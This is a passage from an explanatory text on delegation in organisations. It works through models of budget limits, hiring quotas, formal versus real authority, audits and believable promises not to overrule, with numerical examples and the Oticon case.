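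Anesi and Seidmann show that the principle depends on θ being able to take any value in the range. They keep the rest of Holmström's model but allow only a few evenly spaced values. For example, a building might need no work, a refit costing 10 million or a rebuild costing 20 million. The director can then permit only budgets of 0, 10 and 20 million. A department head with a bias of up to 5 million always picks the right one, so the director loses nothing by letting them choose. This is because the next budget up exceeds what the department head wants by at least as much as the right one falls short.

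With a bias of 8 million that list fails, since the department head would take 10 million for a building that needs no work. The formulas in the paper give a new list of 2, 14 and 22 million. When no work is needed, the department head wants 8 million, which is equally far from 2 and 14 million, and by assumption they take the lower figure. When a refit is needed, they want 18 million, which is equally far from 14 and 22 million, and they again take the lower figure. The budgets are 2, 4 and 2 million too high in the three cases, less than the excess of 8 million that the department head would like. The compromise was impossible with an unbroken range, but it works here because the options are too far apart for the department head to choose a slightly higher budget.

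The more biased department head now has a higher top option than the less biased one, and it is more than the director would ever want to spend. Neither list contains the other, so comparing them does not show who has more discretion. If discretion means how much the chosen budgets vary, the more biased department head has slightly more. The director still does better by appointing the less biased department head, and Anesi and Seidmann prove that this holds throughout their model. As the number of possible values grows, the best list approaches Holmström's interval, so the exception matters most for decisions with only a few distinct cases.

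### Limits that make the agent work

Even the advice to appoint the less biased agent can fail if the agent must first find out the facts. Ball and Gao study an agent who chooses how much effort to put into research, which either reveals θ or reveals nothing. A department head who learns nothing knows only that the right amount is 10 million on average, and so wants 12 million. If the director bans budgets between 10 and 14.5 million, an uninformed department head will choose 10 million. The director would also choose 10 million without any information, but the department head dislikes that amount and so has more reason to do the research.

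An unbiased department head who learned nothing would want a budget of 10 million, just as the director would. Any gap in the permitted budgets that made the head worse off for staying uninformed would also push the budget away from the director's best guess. This is why Ball and Gao find that, for a range of research costs, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none.

They find that a gap combined with a ceiling is best when the bias is small enough, and that a plain interval is best when the bias is large and extra rewards for research produce less and less extra effort. If research is very costly, the principal may even permit one very high decision that both sides consider too high whatever the value of θ. The agent takes it only after learning that θ is very large, and the prospect of taking it encourages the research.

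In Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon (2024), in *Delegation with Endogenous States*, the agent's effort changes the facts themselves. The two sides agree on what to do once the facts are known, so the principal would give the agent complete freedom if effort were not an issue. The best limit depends on what effort does:

- A manager opening a new branch can attract more customers by working harder. The best limit is a floor on the number of staff, because a lazy manager would then be responsible for a large branch with few sales. When effort lowers the right decision instead of raising it, the best limit is a ceiling.
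- A manager building a team can get closer to an ideal mix of skills by screening candidates carefully. The best limit is a floor and a ceiling on the share of employees assigned to each job, which suits only a balanced team.
- An official developing a project can adapt an old one or try something new, which may turn out much better or much worse. The best limit is a gap, so that the official can spend a lot or nothing but cannot fund a mediocre project at a middling level.

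The drawback of these limits is that a hard-working but unlucky manager still ends up with an overstaffed branch. Gerardi and colleagues find that inducing more effort can go together with looser limits, because effort also changes which decisions are likely to be needed.

### Limits on how often the agent may say yes

When an agent makes many yes-or-no decisions, the principal can limit the share that are yes. This works very well if the agent ranks the cases as the principal does but approves too many. The loan officer in the earlier example wanted to approve every loan that was more than 50% likely to be good, while the bank's standard was 2/3. If applications are spread evenly across all probabilities of being good, a third of them meet the bank's standard. A bank that lets the officer approve only a third of a large batch will get the loans it wants, because the officer uses the quota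 on the best ones. Its earnings rise from 0.125 to 0.167 per application. The same quota works on the officer who wanted to approve anything above 25%. It works less well on a small batch, or in a year when the applicants are unusually weak, because the right share is then no longer a third.

Hiring managers may disagree with the firm about which candidates are good, and a quota on the number of hires does not correct this. In *Selecting Applicants*, Frankel (2019) models a firm that hires a fixed number of applicants. The firm sees each applicant's test score but relies on a manager's judgement of the interview. The manager learns useful information from the interview but also favours some applicants for reasons that do not help the firm. Hiring strictly by test score would miss people whose strengths show only in person, while giving the manager full discretion would let in the manager's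 favourites.

Frankel's solution is for the firm to fix the share of applicants the manager must accept at each test score and let the manager choose which ones. The firm should set these shares so that the last person accepted is equally good, on average, at every score. If quality, test scores, interview impressions and biases all follow normal distributions, the shares form an S-shaped curve when plotted against test score. The curve should be steeper if the manager is more biased or less well informed.

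Suppose a test has an average score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a firm hires a fifth of its applicants. With a fairly gentle curve, the firm would accept 12% of those who score 60, 42% of those who score 70 and 79% of those who score 80. With a steeper one, it would accept 3%, 55% and 98%.

The firm can get the same result with a much simpler rule by setting a minimum average test score for the people hired. The gentle curve corresponds to a minimum of about 70 and the steeper one to about 72.5, while hiring strictly by score would give an average of 74. The manager can hire someone who scored 55, but must also hire people who scored higher to make up for it. Each low scorer hired leaves less room for others, so the manager will save these choices for the applicants they feel most strongly about. Some of those will be favourites, which is why a more biased manager needs a higher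 minimum.

The rule needs a reasonably informative test. Frankel notes that without hard information to tell applicants apart, the firm could do little more than let the manager choose freely or accept people at random.

### Limits on purchases

Separate items, such as machines, have no natural order, so the principal cannot simply set a ceiling on the agent's choice. But the principal may still know how far the agent's interests diverge from its own on each item. Khodabakhsh and colleagues give the example of an equipment operator who knows which machine would do the job best but does not pay for it. The firm knows the prices, so it can permit every machine below a certain price. The best list of permitted machines might exclude some cheap ones and include some expensive ones, but a price threshold still achieves at least a third of that list's expected value. This guarantee requires the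 machines' values to be independent, and it fails if the agent also has an outside option of uncertain value that the principal cannot forbid.

Even the best list of permitted options can lead to a far worse result than an unbiased choice. If there are ten machines, each with a 10% chance of being useful, and the operator always picks the most expensive one permitted, the firm has a 10% chance of getting a useful machine whatever it permits. An unbiased operator who knew the machines' values would find a useful one 65% of the time.

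*Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) extends the theory to a purchasing division that negotiates with a supplier. The division knows how much the organisation would benefit from the goods but worries too little about the budget. The supplier knows its own costs, so the division offers a set of prices for different quantities and lets the supplier choose. The organisation therefore has to limit a whole set of offers instead of a single number.

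The organisation should still cap expected spending and let the division make whatever offers it likes within that cap. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation only has to publish a maximum price for each quantity and let the division make any offers below those prices. Thereze and Vaidya say their method extends to several competing suppliers. The result is useful because most purchasing rules have to cover deals whose price and quantity nobody knows in advance.

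### Signs of a badly set limit

A well-set ceiling produces a cluster of choices exactly at the ceiling. With a bias of 2 million, the department head should choose the ceiling of 18 million in a fifth of all years, so a cluster does not by itself mean that the ceiling is too low or that the department head is greedy.

Suppose the director expected this to happen in 20% of years and finds that it happens in 40%. Several explanations fit, and they call for different responses:

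- The bias may be 6 million instead of 2 million. The ceiling should then come down to 14 million.
- The right amount may always lie between 10 and 20 million, instead of between 0 and 20 million. The ceiling of 18 million is then already correct.
- Needs may have risen by 4 million across the board, so that the right amount lies between 4 and 24 million. The ceiling should then go up to 22 million.

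To tell these cases apart, the director has to work out afterwards what the right amount was in the years when the department head took the ceiling. That amount would average 16 million in the first case, 18 million in the second and 20 million in the third. The ceiling is too high if the average is below it and too low if the average is above it. The estimate should not come from the department head, who has an obvious reason to overstate it.

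A ceiling that is never reached is also hard to interpret. A department head with a bias of 2 million never wants more than 22 million, so a ceiling of 25 million would never be reached, and every budget would still be 2 million too high. But even the best ceiling would go unreached for five years in a row about a third of the time. The department head might also be stopping just short of the limit to avoid attention, which these single-decision models do not cover.

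The pattern of choices is more informative when the limit is a gap. In the example of a ban on budgets between 8 and 12 million, the director can count how often the department head chooses exactly 8 million and exactly 12 million. If the bias is 2 million, the ban is worth keeping only if the department head chooses 8 million more than twice as often as 12 million.

Hiring managers who keep to the minimum average test score present a similar problem. When managers differ in Frankel's model, those who are better informed or more biased hire people whose average score just meets the minimum, while the others exceed it. A manager who just meets the minimum may therefore be better informed or more biased than others, and the firm can find out only by tracking how the people that manager hired perform.

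## Deciding how closely to look into the agent's work

The limits in the last section mostly applied to an agent who already knew the facts. Usually somebody has to find them first, and a manager has less reason to investigate if the board investigates every question itself. Aghion and Tirole built their model to study this problem. It covers how closely the board should look into the projects and whether it should keep the right to overrule the manager, since each choice affects the other.

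### The model

A board and its manager face at least three projects, which look identical at first. Each project would bring the company a profit and the manager a private benefit. The board's favourite is worth B to the company and an expected βb to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth b to the manager and an expected αB to the company. Doing nothing gives both sides zero. For each side, at least one project is so bad that it would never choose a project without knowing which is which.

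Events happen in this order:

1. The board decides who will have the right to choose the project. It cannot name the project in a contract, because nobody can describe the projects yet.
2. Both sides investigate at the same time. The board learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The manager does the same with probability e. Each side picks its own probability and bears the cost of the effort, which rises more and more steeply.
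3. The side without the right to decide tells the other side as much as it likes.
4. The side with the right to decide picks a project, or none.

If the board keeps the right, the payoffs are:

- Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the board's cost of effort
- Manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the manager's cost of effort

With probability E the board is informed and picks its own favourite. Otherwise it approves the manager's proposal, if the manager has one. If the board delegates, an informed manager's favourite goes ahead, and the board's suggestion matters only when the manager has found nothing:

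- Board: eαB + (1 − e)EB − the board's cost of effort
- Manager: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − the manager's cost of effort

If neither side changed its effort, delegating would reduce the board's expected payoff by Ee(1 − α)B. This is the chance that both sides are informed, multiplied by what the board loses when the manager's preferred choice replaces its own. Delegation can therefore benefit the board only if it changes how hard the two sides work.

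### What each side gains by looking

Each side increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The benefit of extra effort depends on what would have happened without it:

| | Board's gain from being informed | Manager's gain from being informed |
|---|---|---|
| Board keeps the right | (1 − αe)B | (1 − E)b |
| Board delegates | (1 − e)B | (1 − βE)b |

Setting each of these equal to the marginal cost of that side's effort gives the model's four effort conditions.

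When the board keeps the right to decide, it gets B if it is informed and can expect eαB if it rubber-stamps the manager's proposal. An informed board picks its own favourite whatever the manager has found, so the manager's research matters only if the board has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The more closely the board looks, the less often the manager's research affects the result, so the manager does less of it.

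Delegation changes both gains. An informed manager now always gets b, while an uninformed one can expect only βEb, from the chance that the board will suggest something, so the manager's gain rises from (1 − E)b to (1 − βE)b. The board's gain falls from (1 − αe)B to (1 − e)B, because its knowledge is now useless whenever the manager is informed. The two changes reinforce each other, since a board that looks less gives the manager more reason to work, and a manager who works harder leaves the board less to gain by looking. Delegation therefore raises e and lowers E.

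### An example with numbers

Suppose B and b are both 1, the board's effort costs E², and the manager's costs 0.625e². The marginal costs are then 2E and 1.25e. Aghion and Tirole assume that costs rise without limit as either side approaches certainty. Quadratic costs don't, but they simplify the arithmetic, and no probability in the example gets close to 1.

If the board keeps the right and α and β are both 0.8, the conditions are 2E = 1 − 0.8e and 1.25e = 1 − E. Solving them gives E = 0.265 and e = 0.588. The other cases work the same way:

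| α and β | Who has the right | E | e | Board's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Board | 0.265 | 0.588 | 0.541 | 0.428 |
| 0.8 | Manager | 0.147 | 0.706 | 0.586 | 0.429 |
| 0.4 | Board | 0.405 | 0.476 | 0.354 | 0.304 |
| 0.4 | Manager | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0.319 | 0.410 |

The board should delegate when congruence is 0.8 and keep the right to decide when it is 0.4. With these costs, and with α equal to β, the two options are equally good at a congruence of 0.5. They are also equally good at 1, where both sides want the same project, so it doesn't matter who chooses.

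The board gains about as much from the extra initiative in both cases. At a congruence of 0.8, delegating would lower the board's payoff by 0.031 if nobody changed their effort, and the changes in effort raise it by 0.077. At 0.4, the loss of control lowers the payoff by 0.116, and the changes in effort raise it by 0.080. The manager works much harder in the second case, but to find a project worth only half as much to the board.

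The manager gains almost nothing from delegation at 0.8, where the board benefits from it, but a lot at 0.4, where the board doesn't. So a manager's eagerness for the right to decide is a poor guide to whether the board should grant it.

### How much the board would look if it could bind itself

In this example, a board that keeps formal authority investigates more than is good for it. If congruence were 0.8 and the manager were certain that the board would never investigate, the manager would choose e = 0.8 and the board would get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. That is better than either option in the table.

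However, a board that expects e = 0.8 has a reason to investigate. Being informed would raise its payoff from 0.64 to 1, so it would choose E = 0.18. The manager foresees this and works less. When congruence is 0.4, some investigation is worthwhile, but the best level is E = 0.26, which gives the board a payoff of 0.37.

When investigating is harder, the board therefore approves more projects that it would have rejected if it had looked into them, but the manager also brings it more projects. Aghion and Tirole find that either effect can be larger. The next section discusses overload, urgency, performance pay and a reputation for restraint, all of which can lead a principal to investigate less.

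A board can also wait for a proposal before it investigates. Its gain from being informed is then (1 − α)B, because it could otherwise accept the proposal. The manager also has more reason to work, because the board will no longer look for a project if the manager finds none. Waiting suits a board that mostly trusts its manager. At a congruence of 0.8, E falls to 0.10, e rises to 0.78, and the board gets 0.635, more than it would get by delegating. At 0.4, the board gets 0.321 by waiting instead of 0.354, because it never finds a project when the manager fails to. Aghion and Tirole also warn that a board that starts late may run out of time and have to accept whatever it receives.

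### Why audits have the opposite effect

In ordinary monitoring models, closer checking makes an agent work harder or behave better, as most people would expect. Both sides know in advance what the wrong action is, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling the company's money, and checking makes the principal more likely to catch the agent. If a manager could steal 10,000 and would lose 100,000 if caught, an audit that catches more than one theft in ten is enough to deter the manager.

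In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this kind of checking in a field experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He measured missing spending as the gap between each project's official cost and an estimate by independent engineers. Raising the share of projects that the government audited from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to take part in the monitoring had little effect on average.

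In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows at the start which project is the right one. When a board investigates, it repeats the manager's work, and if it succeeds, the outcome no longer depends on what the manager did. The auditors in Indonesia instead changed what an official could expect to gain by overcharging, and left the road building to the people already doing it.

The same principal can need both kinds of checking. A board can audit its manager's expenses as closely as it likes without weakening the search for a factory site, at least in this model. It should be more careful about commissioning its own study of the sites.

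### What favours keeping the right

A principal who already knows the subject well has little to gain from the agent's initiative. Suppose the board in the factory example has built several similar plants, so it has a 70% chance of knowing the best site without further work. If it delegates to an informed manager, it expects 6 million. If the manager has learned nothing, the board uses its own knowledge and expects 7 million. The board would prefer an ignorant manager, so it might as well keep the decision. This happens whenever E is at least as large as α.

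Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why companies keep decisions about the activities they know best. They also predict that head office will delegate changes that are new to everyone more readily than changes that copy other firms, because it can learn about the copied changes from those firms. They cite some evidence for this prediction but call it weak.

A low α favours keeping the right to decide because the manager's favourite is then worth little to the company. α is likely to be low when a decision affects other divisions or the people who will run the division later. According to Aghion and Tirole, companies have traditionally kept long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions at the centre, and have often left manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment to the divisions.

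A high β also favours keeping the right, because it makes the manager work less under delegation. A manager who would be happy with the board's favourite has less reason to work, since the board might find a good project anyway. When the board keeps the right, β has no effect on effort, because an informed board picks its own favourite in any case. If α is 0.8 and β falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the board's payoff from delegating rises from 0.586 to 0.624, while its payoff from keeping the right stays at 0.541.

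The size of the stakes alone doesn't determine whether the board should delegate. A larger B makes losing control more harmful, but it also makes the board look harder, which discourages the manager more. If B rises from 1 to 1.5 in the example, the advantage of delegating at a congruence of 0.8 grows from 0.046 to 0.091, and the advantage of keeping the right to decide at a congruence of 0.4 grows from 0.035 to 0.127. The importance of a decision is therefore not a sufficient reason to keep it when a good option has yet to be found.

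Delegation also saves the board's time. At a congruence of 0.8, the board's effort reduces its payoff by 0.070 if it keeps the right to decide and by 0.022 if it delegates. Company accounts rarely include this effort. Aghion and Tirole suggest that head office should therefore demand a higher rate of return from activities it runs itself than from those it delegates.

### Decisions that matter more to the agent

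Another argument for delegation has nothing to do with effort. People are more willing to take a job, or to accept less pay, if they can decide the things they care about. Aghion and Tirole mention clothes, hair and life outside work. Letting employees choose these does little for anyone's initiative but can matter a great deal to the employees.

To isolate this argument, they hold both sides' efforts fixed and consider a principal with many decisions to assign, who must leave the agent well enough off to accept the job. The right to decide changes the outcome only when both sides are informed. In that case, delegating costs the principal (1 − α)B and gives the agent (1 − β)b. The principal should keep a decision if

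(1 − α)B / ((1 − β)b)

is above some threshold, and delegate it if the ratio is below. The threshold is the same for every decision, and it is higher when the principal has more trouble getting the agent to accept the job.

Suppose a company can delegate its dress code, its pricing or both. Letting the employee choose the dress code would cost the company 0.1 and be worth 4 to the employee, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.025. Letting the employee set prices would cost the company 40 and be worth 2 to the employee, a ratio of 20. If the company has to give something up, it should start with the dress code. It can then offer a lower wage or take back another decision that it cares about more.

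The chance that both sides are informed multiplies the loss and the gain equally, so it cancels out of their ratio. The principal therefore doesn't need to predict how anyone's effort will change, which makes this argument much easier to apply than the one about initiative. Here high stakes for the principal do favour keeping a decision.

A low β also affects participation. Employees will hand authority to a manager they trust, but those who might be ordered to cover up a scandal or pollute a river have good reason to want the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole think contracts or the law should protect employees from having to obey such orders.

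### When a subordinate keeps quiet

The agent may know something at the start that would make the principal's investigation easier. For instance, a manager might know that the only sites worth considering are the two near the railway. Telling the board this would make it easier for the board to investigate and so raise E.

In this model, a manager who has the right to decide always gains by informing the board. A better-informed board can help if the manager finds nothing, and it can't do harm if the manager finds something.

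A manager who can be overruled gets βb on average if the board becomes informed, and b with probability e if it doesn't. So the manager wants the board to know a little more only if β is greater than e. In the example, when the board keeps the right to decide, the manager will help it become informed at a congruence of 0.8, where e is 0.588, but not at 0.4, where e is 0.476.

Suppose a hint from the manager would reduce the board's cost of looking by a fifth, from E² to 0.8E². At a congruence of 0.4, the hint would raise the board's payoff from 0.354 to 0.376, but it would lower the manager's from 0.304 to 0.300. The manager therefore says nothing. This doesn't rescue the case for delegation. A manager with the right to decide would pass on the hint, but the board would still get only about 0.32. (A hint good enough to raise E from 0.40 to above 0.60 would benefit the manager too, because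 by then the manager would be better off leaving most of the search to the board.)

The boards with the best reason to keep control are therefore also the ones whose managers have the most reason to withhold help. A manager's evasiveness alone does not show that the board has kept too much control.

This result can reverse if passing on the information takes the manager some effort. A manager who has the right to decide and is nearly certain to find a project alone then has no reason to make that effort. A subordinate who trusts the board may still think it worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole also doubt that an independent agent would be so open if money could change hands later. Such an agent might hide that both sides want the same project in order to demand payment for choosing it.

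### When rubber-stamping is worse than doing nothing

Formal authority is useless to an uninformed board only because approving the manager's proposal is better than building nothing. In the factory example, the manager's favourite has a 40% chance of earning nothing. If it instead had a 40% chance of losing 20 million, the board would expect to lose 2 million (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2) and would reject the proposal. The manager would then have no real authority, and no reason to do the research unless the manager could persuade the board.

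Whether the manager can persuade the board depends on the kind of evidence. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify immediately and without effort, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. If the manager can prove which site would lose money, an uninformed board can refuse to approve anything until it has seen that proof. It then approves the manager's choice between the remaining sites. So formal authority can be useful even to a board that knows nothing, if it can ask for evidence it can check.

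Delegation is a poor remedy here. It would restore the manager's initiative, but the manager would use it to choose projects that lose the company money on average. A principal who suspects that α is negative should first try to exclude the worst options or insist on proof.

### The safe project that suits only the agent

Delegation can also reduce the agent's effort. A referee raised this possibility with Aghion and Tirole, who deal with it in a footnote. Suppose there is one more project, perhaps refurbishing the manager's own offices, that the manager understands without any research. The manager would enjoy it, but it would lose the company money.

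If the board keeps the right to decide, it will reject the refurbishment, and the manager's effort is the same as before. If the board delegates, a manager who has learned nothing can refurbish the offices instead of waiting for the board's suggestion. Let the refurbishment be worth 0.5 to the manager and let α and β be 0.4. Under delegation, the manager then gains only 1 − 0.5 from research, and the manager's effort, e, is 0.4. That is less than the 0.476 when the board keeps the right to decide, and less than the 0.762 under delegation without this project.

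Aghion and Tirole reply that a sensible contract would rule the project out. If both sides know about it in advance, the board can forbid it when it delegates. If they learn only later what it would involve, the board can keep a veto for that case alone. Either way, delegation again raises the agent's effort. This answer seems right, but it means the case for delegating to encourage initiative depends on the board having already identified the agent's comfortable fallback and ruled it out.

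The gaps described in the last section work the same way, although the fallback they remove doesn't have to be a bad project. According to Ball and Gao, the economist Dezső Szalay showed in 2005 that such a gap can help even when both sides want the same thing.

The effect of banning an option depends on which one the principal bans. *Constraining to Motivate* (2021) models an agent who wants to keep the job and can play safe by taking a moderate action without learning anything. Banning that action can make the agent do the research. Banning the status quo can have the same effect, because the principal then replaces an agent who takes the moderate action, so that action is no longer safe. Banning the option that is most valuable to an informed agent does not help, because it leaves the safe choice open and removes the reward for learning. A nervous principal might still ban that option,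 because it often looks the most dangerous.

### When closer attention encourages the agent

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal's knowledge replaces the agent's. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) considers a case in which the principal's knowledge adds to the agent's. The agent looks for an idea, and the principal then investigates whether it is good. Without further information, both would approve the idea, but investigation can reveal that it would harm the principal, the agent or both.

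Suppose 60% of a design team's ideas are worth 2 to the team and 2 to its boss. Another 30% have a hidden flaw and are worth −2 to each. The remaining 10% are beautiful but too expensive, so they are worth 1 to the team and −2 to the boss. If the boss approves everything unseen, an idea is worth 0.7 to the team on average. If the boss always investigates and rejects the flawed and overly expensive ideas, the average rises to 1.2. The team loses a few designs it would have liked but avoids many failures, so it has more reason to come up with ideas.

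With the last two shares swapped, 10% of ideas have a flaw and 30% are too expensive. An idea is then worth 1.3 to the team if the boss never looks and 1.2 if the boss always does, so checking discourages the team, as it does in Aghion and Tirole's model. Orzach and Quist find that, in general, when the principal keeps the right to decide, checking encourages the agent if the ideas an informed principal would reject are, taken together, bad for the agent.

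Delegation can backfire in the first case. A boss who can no longer reject the expensive designs gains less by investigating, and so investigates only three-quarters as often if the cost of doing so is quadratic. The team then learns about fewer flaws and puts in less effort than if the boss could still reject those designs. Orzach and Quist also prove that a principal who chooses well will delegate only when it motivates the agent. This may explain why delegation looks so motivating in companies that use it, even though it would demotivate agents in some of the companies that don't.

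Orzach and Quist's main example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. Apple's designers often described such interventions as motivating. Orzach and Quist attribute this to Jobs's ability to see flaws that the designers had missed and to the taste he shared with them. With a boss who cared mainly about cutting costs, the same attention would have been micromanagement. The example fits the model well, but it is one famous company, and the accounts come largely from Jobs's biographer.

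Competition is another reason for the manager to have some involvement. In *Employee Initiative and Managerial Control*, Rantakari (2012) models a manager and an employee who can both come up with ideas, and finds that the employee shows the most initiative when the manager keeps formal authority and is involved to a limited extent. In a 2010 draft, Rantakari describes how a little effort by the manager increases the employee's effort, because their ideas compete, while too much crowds it out.

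Before checking less, a principal can look at what past checks led to. If the principal mostly replaced the agent's workable proposals with their own projects, the agent has probably learned that careful research is wasted. If the checks mostly caught mistakes that the agent was glad to avoid, checking less would save the principal time but might also give the agent less reason to try.

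## Making a promise not to overrule believable

In the last section's example, a board that mostly trusted its manager would have gained from promising not to investigate, but the manager had no reason to believe the promise. Delegation has a similar weakness, because a board that learns its manager has picked the wrong site will want to take the decision back, and inside a company it usually can.

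Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, use this to object to the models described so far. They argue that nobody inside an organisation can delegate a decision by contract, because the boss can always reverse what a subordinate decides, so delegated rights are "loaned, not owned". A court will hold a company to its contract with a supplier, but it will rarely hear a division manager's complaint that head office cancelled a project. A company can securely transfer the right to decide only by selling the division, and Baker and colleagues suggest that some companies sell units for this reason.

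The objection does not apply in every case. Aghion and Tirole point out that a charter or the law can give an agent a right that the principal cannot take back. Company directors have such a right, since shareholders can overrule them only on a few matters, such as a merger. For most managers, though, delegation rests only on a promise not to overrule.

### When a boss keeps the promise

In the model of Baker and colleagues, a subordinate searches for projects they would like to carry out. Some would also benefit the boss, and the rest would harm the boss. A boss who sees the payoffs and keeps control rejects the harmful ones, so part of the search is wasted and the subordinate searches less. Promising to approve everything gets the boss more search, but the boss then has to accept some harmful projects. The two deal with each other repeatedly, and if the boss ever breaks the promise, the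 subordinate stops believing it and the boss controls every decision from then on.

The boss therefore weighs one gain now against a smaller loss in every later period. Let G be the most the boss could gain from a single overruling, and L the amount by which delegation beats control in each period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The promise holds if

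G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ G/(G + L)

As an illustration, let L be 0.046, the advantage of delegating at a congruence of 0.8 in the last section. Let G be 1, the board's gain from overruling when the manager's favourite is worth nothing to the company. The discount factor must then be at least 1/1.046, or about 0.956. G is the gain in the worst case because the board knows what the favourite is worth when it decides whether to overrule, and it must be willing to keep its promise even then. The average gain from overruling would be only 0.2, since the favourite is worth 0.8 on average.

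In a one-off dealing, breaking the promise brings no later loss, so no promise of this kind is believable. If the board makes one such decision a year, a discount factor of 0.956 corresponds to an interest rate of 4.6%. The discount factor also depends on the chance that the relationship will end. If there is a 5% chance each year that new owners will replace the board, the factor is at most 0.95, and the promise fails even if the directors care about next year as much as this one. The promise is much easier to keep when decisions are frequent. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, a board that made one such decision every month could resist a gain of up to about 10.7.

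High stakes are a problem mainly when they are unusual. If every decision became twice as important to the boss, G and L would both double and the condition would stay the same. A single decision ten times as important as the others raises G to 10 and leaves L almost unchanged, so the discount factor has to be at least 0.995. Baker and colleagues make the general point that the feasibility of the promise depends on extreme payoffs, even though the value of delegating depends on average ones. A manager whose small decisions have gone unchallenged for years therefore has little reason to expect that the boss won't overrule a decision about a merger.

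The condition also assumes that the subordinate never forgives. With a loss of 0.046 per period, distrust must last at least 22 periods to outweigh a gain of 1, however patient the board is.

A lower salary can make the promise more believable if the subordinate values the freedom to decide. Suppose 80% of the projects a subordinate likes earn the boss 1 and the rest lose 0.5. With the manager's effort costs from the last section, delegation is worth 0.048 more per period to the boss and 0.144 more to the subordinate. The boss's gain alone makes the promise believable only if the discount factor is at least 0.91. If the subordinate accepts a salary 0.144 lower in return for the freedom, a boss who breaks the promise also loses that saving, so a discount factor of 0.72 is enough.

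### Why small corrections are easier to resist

The finance director's promise is easier to believe than the board's, because the director never gains much by cutting a particular budget. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a principal in this position who faces a new agent in each period, and each agent can see how the principal treated earlier agents. If the principal breaks a promise, later agents give only the vague advice described earlier.

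For the best ceiling at each bias, the condition gives these results:

| Bias d | Gain from overruling once | Loss per period without trust | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.009 | 0.95 |

Even a very impatient director can keep the promise when the bias is 2 million (0.1). With a bias of 8 million (0.4), the temptation to overrule is 16 times as large, and the director loses less by breaking the promise because a ceiling is only slightly better than deciding alone.

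Alonso and Matouschek find that when a director is too impatient for a promised ceiling to be believable, the best arrangement is a short list of options. With a bias of 2 million and a discount factor of 0.2, for example, the director could allow budgets of about 2.3, 7 and 15.7 million. Each is only 1 million more than the director would choose after seeing which one the department head picks, so the gain from overruling falls from 0.010 to 0.0025. The director's loss is 0.018, compared with 0.031 from advice alone. Alonso and Matouschek compare this to a dean who lets a department hire two junior professors or one senior professor, but not three juniors, even when the junior candidates are unusually good.

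An impatient director might do better to give up the decision permanently, for instance by outsourcing it, since the loss would be only 0.010. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007), the published version of the paper, confirms that outsourcing can be best only when the principal's power to commit is small enough.

### When the subordinate makes the promise

In the second model of Baker and colleagues, the boss can't judge a project before approving it and learns the payoff only afterwards. The boss lets the subordinate choose the projects on the understanding that they will benefit both sides, so the subordinate, rather than the boss, is tempted to cheat.

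The strength of this arrangement depends on what the boss would do after discovering a harmful project. Suppose again that 80% of the projects the subordinate likes earn the boss 1. If the others lose 2, an average project still earns the boss 0.4, so a boss who had lost all trust would go on approving everything. This is a weak threat, so the arrangement needs a discount factor of at least 0.95, even if the two sides can adjust the salary. If the harmful projects lose 5 instead, an average project loses 0.2, and a boss without trust would reject everything. The subordinate then has far more to lose, so a discount factor of 0.57 is enough, and the boss can rely more on the subordinate even though the harmful projects are worse.

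### A promise that staff stopped believing

*Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) describes what happened when the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon delegated on a large scale without binding its managers. In 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, abolished most departments and titles. Any employee could start a project, and employees chose which projects to join. A committee of Kolind and three other managers had to approve each project under a simple formal test: the project had to fit Oticon's business and earn a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30%.

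After approving projects, the committee often stopped them or moved their staff elsewhere. It thought a flexible company had to work this way, because any written plan would soon be out of date. Employees, who had heard that they were working in something like a free market, became increasingly frustrated. At a 1995 meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!", they complained that managers interrupted projects for no clear reason and that the company was better at starting projects than at finishing them. From 1996 Oticon brought back more layers of management. The new managers examined ideas more carefully before approving them and announced that they would stick to approved projects.

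Foss considers the broken promise the most likely main cause of the retreat, but other causes also fit. Oticon had about 70 projects running at once and kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest, and many employees joined more projects than they had time for. The experiment also did a lot of good. Product development time halved, and the profit margin rose from 1.8% in 1991 to 17.9% in 1994. The case shows how interference can discourage staff, but it is weak evidence that Oticon would have done better with more restraint from the start.

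Foss suggests that managers can commit themselves by staying ignorant of the details or by making interference painful to themselves, for example by announcing a policy of restraint or investing in the company. Kolind had invested about 25 million kroner in Oticon and still interfered, which isn't surprising, since he thought that stopping weak projects was good for the company. Extra layers of management may work better, because they keep the chief executive further from the details, and a chief executive who overrules a project also overrules every manager in between.

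More recent evidence suggests that frequent intervention can be useful. In *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss describes a study he did with Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock of 528 units in a European financial services company. Units did more to carry out head office's strategy if they belonged to functions, such as IT, where staff saw head office intervene often. Foss and colleagues think that staff learn what head office wants from visible, regular intervention, and are left guessing when intervention is rare. This doesn't contradict the model, because the study measured how well units carried out plans that head office had already made, whereas the model is about finding new projects. Also, when staff expect head office to intervene regularly, intervening doesn't break a promise to them.

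### Having too many people to supervise

A principal can also keep formal authority but make it less tempting to use. Aghion and Tirole consider a board that supervises several managers with separate projects. The more managers the board supervises, the harder it is to look closely at any one of them.

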